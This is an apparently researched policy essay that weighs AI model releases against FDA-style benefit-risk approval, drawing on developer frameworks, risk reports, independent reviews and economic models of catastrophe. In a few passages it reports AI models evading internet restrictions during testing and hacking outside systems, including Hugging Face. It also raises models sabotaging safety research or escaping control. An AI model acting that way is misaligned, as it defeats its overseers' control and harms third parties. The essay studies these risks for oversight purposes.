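According to thezvi, Anthropic quantifies the risk for one threat, a novel biological weapon, and estimates the chance that it causes a catastrophe at about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying the chances that someone seriously tries to make such a weapon (1–10% for each potential attacker), that the attempt succeeds (1–10%), and that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape (5–20% per decade).

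Suppose such a catastrophe would kill 15 million people, roughly the World Health Organization's estimate for the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that AI models make it a tenth more likely. The expected number of deaths per decade is then:

- low estimate: 15,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 0.1 = 75
- high estimate: 15,000,000 × 1/50 × 0.1 = 30,000

The rating "low" could describe either 75 expected deaths or 30,000. A benefit that easily justifies the first might not justify the second, so anyone checking Anthropic's determination needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

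The ratings also depend on safeguards that may not be working. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The company found no evidence of misuse, but the problem is the same as with the insulin pump's failed alarm.

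### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers mainly argue that the remaining risk is low. None of the three frameworks described here requires the company to estimate how large a model's benefits are.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A group of employees reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This marginal-risk argument is harder to abuse because OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

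The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, shows the framework in use. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards. This was a cautious way to handle uncertainty, but OpenAI still based the decision on risk alone.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body within the company must accept it before general release. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had reached none of these levels.

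Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 built marginal risk into its thresholds. Its highest category was for models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a model that only matched existing tools would not qualify. Meta emphasised that AI's tremendous potential benefits are the reason to develop it, but the framework set no test for whether a particular model has them. In April 2026, Meta introduced a new framework with the model Muse Spark, which it judged to be within safe margins for the severe risks it had measured.

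### Releases that developers restricted or delayed

Developers do sometimes hold models back. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because attackers could have exploited its ability to find security flaws. Those organisations could meanwhile use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. This is the closest any developer has come to narrowing an indication, since it kept much of the benefit and avoided much of the risk.

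In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more capable model, "Model 2", which it used internally but had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A version of Astra is now public. Keeping a model internal removes the risk that customers will misuse it, but not the risk that it will sabotage the developer's own work or speed up AI research.

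On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

All these decisions were responses to risk. A developer that took benefit-risk determinations seriously would also occasionally hold back a model because it offered too little benefit, as the FDA does with devices. This is much less likely, because a company can decline to sell a useless product without calling the decision a safety measure.

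### Rules from outside

The European Union's AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law. Article 9 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reduce risks in the same order as device manufacturers do, starting with the design. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The EU's medical device regulation uses nearly the same language but also requires manufacturers to weigh the risks against benefits. Article 9 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it.

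Frontier models come under separate provisions for general-purpose AI. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has refused to sign. A signatory must define criteria for accepting each severe risk, usually as levels of capability. It must then judge each risk and the overall risk, and go ahead only if they are acceptable.

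The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for test errors, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer accepts a model only if it raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by less than 10 percentage points. Testers measure a rise of 8 points but may have missed some of what the model can do. A 5-point margin lowers the limit for the measured rise to 5 points, so the model fails. Each developer sets its own criteria and margin, as a device manufacturer does under ISO 14971, so how strict these are depends largely on whether anyone outside the company challenges them.

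Neither set of rules requires evidence of benefit. A developer could comply fully with a model that helps nobody.

The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard.

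### What independent reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating, and criticised the rigour of the argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

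The terms of these reviews matter as much as the verdicts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. For the review of automated research, METR saw extensive other data and had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything. These terms were better, but Anthropic still chooses what to show reviewers, whereas the FDA can refuse a product if the sponsor withholds data the agency needs.

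*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, which leaves them free to define "acceptable" risk to suit their needs.

Developers also rarely combine separate risks into an overall judgement. Under their frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly assess one category of risk at a time. Anthropic promises an overall assessment, but in February it stated only that each threat was low. Some device manufacturers make the same mistake when they evaluate overall residual risk under clause 8 of ISO 14971.

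For AI the mistake may be worse, because one threat can increase the others. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. A model that sabotages safety research would make the other threats more likely. The combined risk could therefore be greater than the sum of four risks that each look low in isolation.

Anthropic's determination covers only catastrophic risks. The company handles others, such as users' delusions or self-harm, under separate policies. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) describes an assessment of the company that includes job losses, mass surveillance, elections and young people's mental health. Some of these harms are far more probable than a catastrophe, and a drug company couldn't leave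 common side effects out of its application just because it had a separate policy on them.

Many experts reject Anthropic's conclusion. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, which the Center for AI Safety published the day before the company's shares went on sale. The signatures show that not everyone who would bear the risk has agreed to it, though they don't show that the signatories are right.

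### Why developers go ahead

Developers justify releasing these models mainly by pointing to competition. They argue that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will continue, and the careful one will lose its influence over safety research and regulation. This argument is serious for a company that is behind or level with its rivals, but much weaker for the leader, which sets the pace that others feel they must match. Anthropic partly accepts this. It has promised that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Its November pause also shows that a leading company can stop releasing models without waiting for the others, although it can keep developing them in the meantime.

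Developers also say they learn from use, because millions of users will find faults that no laboratory test would. Anthropic used its experience with one Claude model as evidence about the safety of the next. It also says that a company can make safety practices cheap and workable only by using them on real frontier models. The argument about learning from use is convincing for faults that are frequent, visible and easy to correct.

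The argument for learning from use is less convincing for rare or hidden risks. thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Learning from use also requires the ability to undo a release. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests because it could not take the weights back after publishing them.

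The last reason is that the benefits are too broad to measure in advance. A drug is approved for specific uses, but people use the same AI model to write software, study proteins and read Shakespeare, and its developer can't predict most of what they will do with it. The developer therefore can't total the benefits before release, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the ones it has already counted. Anthropic could include the security flaws and the faster Ebola reports in its next Risk Report, where readers could compare them with the risks.

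## Putting an AI release through the medical procedure

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose AI model and wants to replace it with a more capable one. The table lists the main steps of a medical approval and how much of each step an AI developer could carry out today.

| Medical step | Today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use | Partly possible | A developer can list uses, but people will find many others |
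| Acceptance criteria set in advance | Partly possible | Developers limit what a model can do, but rarely the probability and severity of harm |
| A total of the residual risks | Missing | Nobody has an accepted way to add them up |
| Measured benefit over a comparator | Partly possible | Trials can measure it for particular uses, but not for the whole model |
| Conditions | Possible | A developer that runs the model on its own computers controls who uses it |
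| A way to withdraw | Possible for hosted models, missing for published weights | Nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded |

### Use, criteria and total risk

Developers already publish documents describing what a model is for and where it performs badly. But most organisations do not list foreseeable misuses systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). An insulin pump can be misused in perhaps a few dozen ways, but the ways to misuse an AI model depend on the instructions people give it and the tools they connect to it, so no list will be complete.

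A developer could still start with a few indications, as drug companies do, and supply evidence for each. These might include software development and medical note-taking. But a patient normally has to go through a doctor to get a drug for an unapproved use, whereas anyone can ask a general-purpose model for anything.

Other dangerous industries state their risk limits in numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on capabilities instead, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A capability shows that a harm is possible but not how probable it is, because the probability also depends on how many people want to cause the harm and what other obstacles they face.

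A developer could easily write down a numerical limit on risk, but showing that a particular model meets it would be hard. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the probability and severity of each harm, leaving a safety margin, and settling for "good, not perfect" thresholds.

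Adding up the risks is harder still, and Ziosi and colleagues call this step underdeveloped. The risks include stolen money, deaths and discrimination, which have no common unit. A panel could weight them, as one did for the insulin pump, but the pump's manufacturer also knew roughly how many injuries to expect. An AI developer can estimate only some of the risks, and adding those up would leave out some of the largest.

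### Conditions and withdrawal

A developer that hosts a model and gives customers access over the internet has more control than a drug company over who uses its product and how. It can check who its customers are, block dangerous subjects and give a few organisations access first. It can also monitor every request, whereas a pharmacist can't see what a patient does with the pills at home.

Conditions can also apply to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised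 to host such evaluators. FDA inspectors do similar work in drug factories, but they don't need the company's invitation.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in mid-2026 with Claude Fable, one of its most capable models. The US government had used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable, even if they lived in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the model down, then brought it back weeks later with tighter safeguards. A medical regulator would have had to give its reasons, but Cato complains that nobody knows what made Fable too dangerous to sell or what would make it safe enough.

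### Measuring what the new model adds

If the company holds back the new model, its customers still have the old one, so the relevant benefit is what the new model adds, not the benefit of AI as a whole.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured something close to this. People did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different ages. On at least some of the tasks, the time they needed fell by about 10.7% for each year of progress in the models. A developer could measure this useful gain before release, but saved working time is hard to weigh against deaths.

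Medical researchers also run trials of AI. An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a randomised study from April 2026, in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases. They did two with ordinary internet searches and reference works, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. This design can show whether AI helps doctors, but not whether GPT-5.4 helps them more than the previous model. To test that, the researchers would need to give some of the doctors the older model.

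Choosing an endpoint is also awkward. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that some outcomes are easier to attribute to the AI, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many other causes. A better answer on a test case is rather like a surrogate endpoint.

### An invented calculation

Suppose that releasing the new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. All the figures in this example are invented.

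10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The true figure is 100 expected deaths if the probability estimate is ten times too high, and 10,000 if it is ten times too low. An error of that size would not be surprising, since Anthropic's range for a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon spans a factor of 400.

Suppose the old model would prevent 20,000 deaths over the next year, for example through better medical care, and the new one would prevent 21,500. The new model's benefit is 1,500 additional lives saved. The company could instead sell the new model only to vetted organisations, which would still save 1,000 of those lives and cut the risk by 90%.

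| Expected lives saved, minus expected deaths (invented) | Risk is 1 in 100,000 | Risk is 1 in 10,000 | Risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, compared with the old model | 1,400 | 500 | −8,500 |
| Restricted release, compared with the old model | 990 | 900 | 0 |
| Full release, wrongly credited with all the benefits of AI | 21,400 | 20,500 | 11,500 |

The last row passes at every level of risk because the new model's benefit includes 20,000 lives that the old model would have saved anyway. The row also leaves out the old model's risks, which belong in any comparison with having no AI.

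With the right comparator, the full release is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 1 in 6,700 (1,500 divided by 10 million). Nobody can establish that by counting releases that passed without a catastrophe. Even 100 of them would be compatible with a risk of 3% per release, and it would take about 20,000 to rule out a risk of 1 in 6,700.

A drug that killed 1 in 10,000 of its 10 million users would also cause 1,000 deaths. But if doctors recognised the pattern, the FDA could act after the first few dozen deaths. With the AI model, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody dies and the release looks harmless. If the catastrophe happens, withdrawing the model may save nobody.

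Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. They describe robust decision making as one alternative, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners look for an option that does tolerably well under many sets of assumptions, rather than the best option under one. In the table, that option is the restricted release. It gives up 410 expected lives if the risk is lowest, but avoids a loss of 8,500 if the risk is highest.

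### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The most careful attempts to weigh AI's benefits against the risk of catastrophe consider advanced AI as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, compares using advanced AI with forgoing it. He assumes that consumption per person grows by 10% a year with it and 2% without it, but that using it carries a one-time risk of human extinction. He then calculates the risk at which the two options are equally good.

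| Highest risk of extinction worth taking | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing has almost no ceiling (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Wellbeing has a ceiling | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Wellbeing approaches its ceiling faster | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The rows differ only in how much people gain from being richer. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In the middle row, each doubling closes half the remaining gap between wellbeing and its upper limit.

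Jones places people on this scale using evidence that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their annual consumption. In the middle row, that puts the average American at 6, and the ceiling is 7. Even unlimited wealth can therefore add only one point, which is not worth more than a one-in-seven (14%) chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth would eventually add much of that point anyway, which lowers the cut-off to 7.1%.

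Longer lives are worth much more because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. In the last column, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, which makes a life only about a third more valuable because Jones gives less weight to later years. That gain is worth a risk of up to a quarter, which accounts for most of the 29% and the 26.5%.

Jones calls the results for log utility unappealing. With true log utility, any chance of survival would justify a gamble for unlimited wealth, so there is good reason to distrust the top row. The lower rows are more believable, but they still range from 1.9% to 29%, depending mostly on whether AI halves the death rate, which nobody has measured.

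The answer also depends heavily on the size of the risk. In Jones's simpler version with log utility, if using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, with a total risk of about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is never to start. Jones describes both rates as "completely made up".

He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and their cut-offs would be lower.

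A developer could apply Jones's reasoning to a single release. For a small change, the percentage gain in everyone's consumption has to be at least six times the added risk of extinction, whichever row of the table is right. A risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires a permanent gain of at least 0.06%. If the gain lasts only six months, because a competitor would have released an equally good model by then, and later years are discounted by 2% a year, it has to be about 100 times as large, or 6%. One new model is very unlikely to raise everyone's consumption that much.

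### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of money and arrives at a much higher figure. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore raises life expectancy if:

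(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% cut-off assumes 1,400 years of life with superintelligence and gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Even with 1,400 years, discounting later years by 3% a year, as Bostrom does in some of his later calculations, would lower it to about 44%.

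The other assumption is that the choice is now or never. Bostrom drops it later in the paper, which makes a large difference. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a fifth every year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60%. Bostrom's figures imply that about 1 person in 40 dies during that year, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, waiting raises the chance of survival only from 95% to 96%, which is not worth the deaths. The benefit of waiting equals the loss from those deaths at a risk of about 11%.

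Even 11% is probably too high. Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, not 1 in 40. At that rate, it makes sense to wait until the risk falls to about 4%. Someone can therefore accept the full 1,400 years and still conclude that launching at a 10% risk would be a serious mistake.

Bostrom's own calculations mostly favour waiting no more than a few years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months before using it widely, because researchers will learn most once they can study the real system. One version is much closer to how the FDA works than the 97% figure is, because the launch date depends on safety tests, with repeated passes bringing it forward and failures pushing it back.

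He explicitly considers only people who are alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he has argued elsewhere that even very long delays could then be justified. Jones finds that caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off. In the bottom row of his table, where consumption is unlimited, the cut-off falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't reduce death rates, but rises from 27% to 91% if AI halves them.

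The paper has annoyed some people. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that people would quote the calculation in favour of speeding up AI, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The reader's worry is reasonable, because 97% is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

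The 1,400 years count as a benefit of a single release only if holding it back would mean never building superintelligence. If the release brings superintelligence forward by a month, it saves at most the people who would have died in that month, about 5 million. Saving that many people would justify only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of killing everyone.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

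The FDA's final decision is a qualitative judgement, so it would be unfair to demand a formula from AI developers. But the FDA bases that judgement on measurements. When it assessed lecanemab, it knew the size of the benefit, the margin of error and the rate of brain swelling.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why risks are easier to assess for drugs. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know what to look for, how to measure it and what it leads to. With frontier AI, people may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they can list, and there may be others that nobody has thought of, which testers can't look for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks ran stress tests, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than in real use, which a drug can't do.

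Evidence about AI models is also harder to pool. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so doctors can combine results from thousands of people. Customers adapt AI models and connect them to other software, so evidence about one version may not apply to another.

The most important moral difference is consent. A patient who accepts a 1% chance of dying from an implant also gets the chance of relief, but a virus engineered with AI's help would kill people who had never used AI or agreed to the risk. Medicine has some similar cases, such as opioids that reach people without a prescription, but the FDA can usually assume that most of the harm will be to people who chose the treatment.

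People who would all benefit from AI may still want to take different amounts of risk. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. Jones makes a similar point about poor people, who gain more from growth. A doctor can give a drug to some patients and not others, but a risk of extinction falls on everyone, including people who don't accept it.

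Some AI harms are also irreversible. A gene therapy is too, but its damage stays with the patient, whereas published weights and instructions for a weapon can spread to anyone. The argument that regulators can approve early and correct mistakes later therefore holds for some AI harms, such as bad medical advice from a hosted model, but not for the worst ones.

Finally, an AI model might hurt people before it is released, unlike an unapproved drug sitting in a laboratory. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A regulator that controlled only public release would have had no authority over that test.

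### Can anyone run a trial of a general technology?

No trial could cover everything people do with a general-purpose model, but a drug trial usually covers only one condition too. A developer could choose the ten most common or most valuable uses, randomly assign people to the new model or the old one, and report the difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a harder kind of trial, which studied a risk rather than a benefit. The researchers randomly assigned novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on five tasks that together represent a genetic engineering procedure. The participants worked in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered the trial in advance, as drug companies do. If such a trial is possible for laboratory work, it is certainly possible for writing software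 or answering medical questions.

The objection is partly right, though. That trial can show whether AI makes novices better at laboratory work, which is one of several steps towards a biological weapon, but not how many people would try to make one. No trial of a reasonable size could detect a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and a trial also misses effects on people outside it, such as workers who lose their jobs. But being unable to measure the worst risks is not a good reason to leave the benefits unmeasured.

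Speed is a more practical problem, because a model may be out of date before a long trial ends. An eight-week trial would still fit between releases if the developer planned it before training finished.

### Does delay cost lives?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could be worse than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Delay does cause losses, and medical regulators have to count them too. But the old model stays on sale, so the only loss is the new model's extra benefit during the delay.

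In the invented example, a three-month delay would lose a quarter of 1,500 lives, or 375. Three months of testing and repairs are worthwhile if they reduce expected deaths from the model by more than that, for example from 1,000 to 500. If the model were expected to cause only 100 deaths to begin with, the delay couldn't prevent enough deaths to be worthwhile. The objection is therefore a good argument against long reviews of low-risk models.

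*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post, warns that a developer that delays only the public release can keep using the model internally to build a better one. The gap between what the company has and what the public has seen then grows. Outside researchers have less time to find problems, and the company gains power over everyone else. The post tentatively recommends delaying release only if the developer also slows development and internal use.

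This argument is strong if the main danger is an AI system escaping control inside the company, or a company becoming too powerful, but much weaker if the danger is customers misusing the model, as in the invented example. The post accepts that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's combination of required testing and a veto *approval regulation*. The two parts reinforce each other, because a company that can't sell without good evidence has a strong incentive to produce it.

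The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes the same point in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argues that fines don't have this effect on rich technology companies, which budget for them. This seems to be the best argument for approval. Developers could already be testing each new model against the old one, but their sales don't depend on it.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his pioneering work on AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He said drug companies spend about a billion dollars on the work needed to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

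Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes oversight that starts before release. Developers would first have to tell the government about very large training runs, and might eventually need permission for them. Regulators could later decide on release too, using independent tests. Requiring permission before training would cover developers' internal use of a model before release, which a release decision comes too late to cover.

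Hinton and Belfield both want developers to show that a model is safe, but neither proposal requires them to show that it is useful. That would make the regulator more like a nuclear safety authority than the FDA, which rejects a useless drug however mild its side effects. A safety test alone is simpler to apply, but the regulator would need a fixed limit on risk because it would have no benefit to weigh the risk against.

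Critics say approval favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and delays. In response, Belfield proposes regulating only the largest training runs, which few companies can pay for. This works as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training methods could let many small organisations build such models, and a regulator might not know who those organisations were.

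The Cato Institute objects that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but thinks the current American system is worse in some ways. That system is officially voluntary, and Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Yet the government had just forced Fable off the market without publishing its evidence. In late July, it was still unclear how the reviews would work or which models they would cover (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026).

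Cato's complaint supports one part of the FDA's procedure, because an agency that has to publish its criteria and explain its decisions has less room for favouritism than officials who negotiate in private. Another option is a body like FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to police its own brokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a new agency, but the companies it judged would fund it.

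Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation would fit AI badly if governments simply copied it now, but that better tests and experience with other rules could improve the fit. The history of drug regulation supports them, since the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of clinical trials. But drug regulators could learn from mistakes that harmed a limited number of patients, and an AI regulator might not get that chance with the worst risks.
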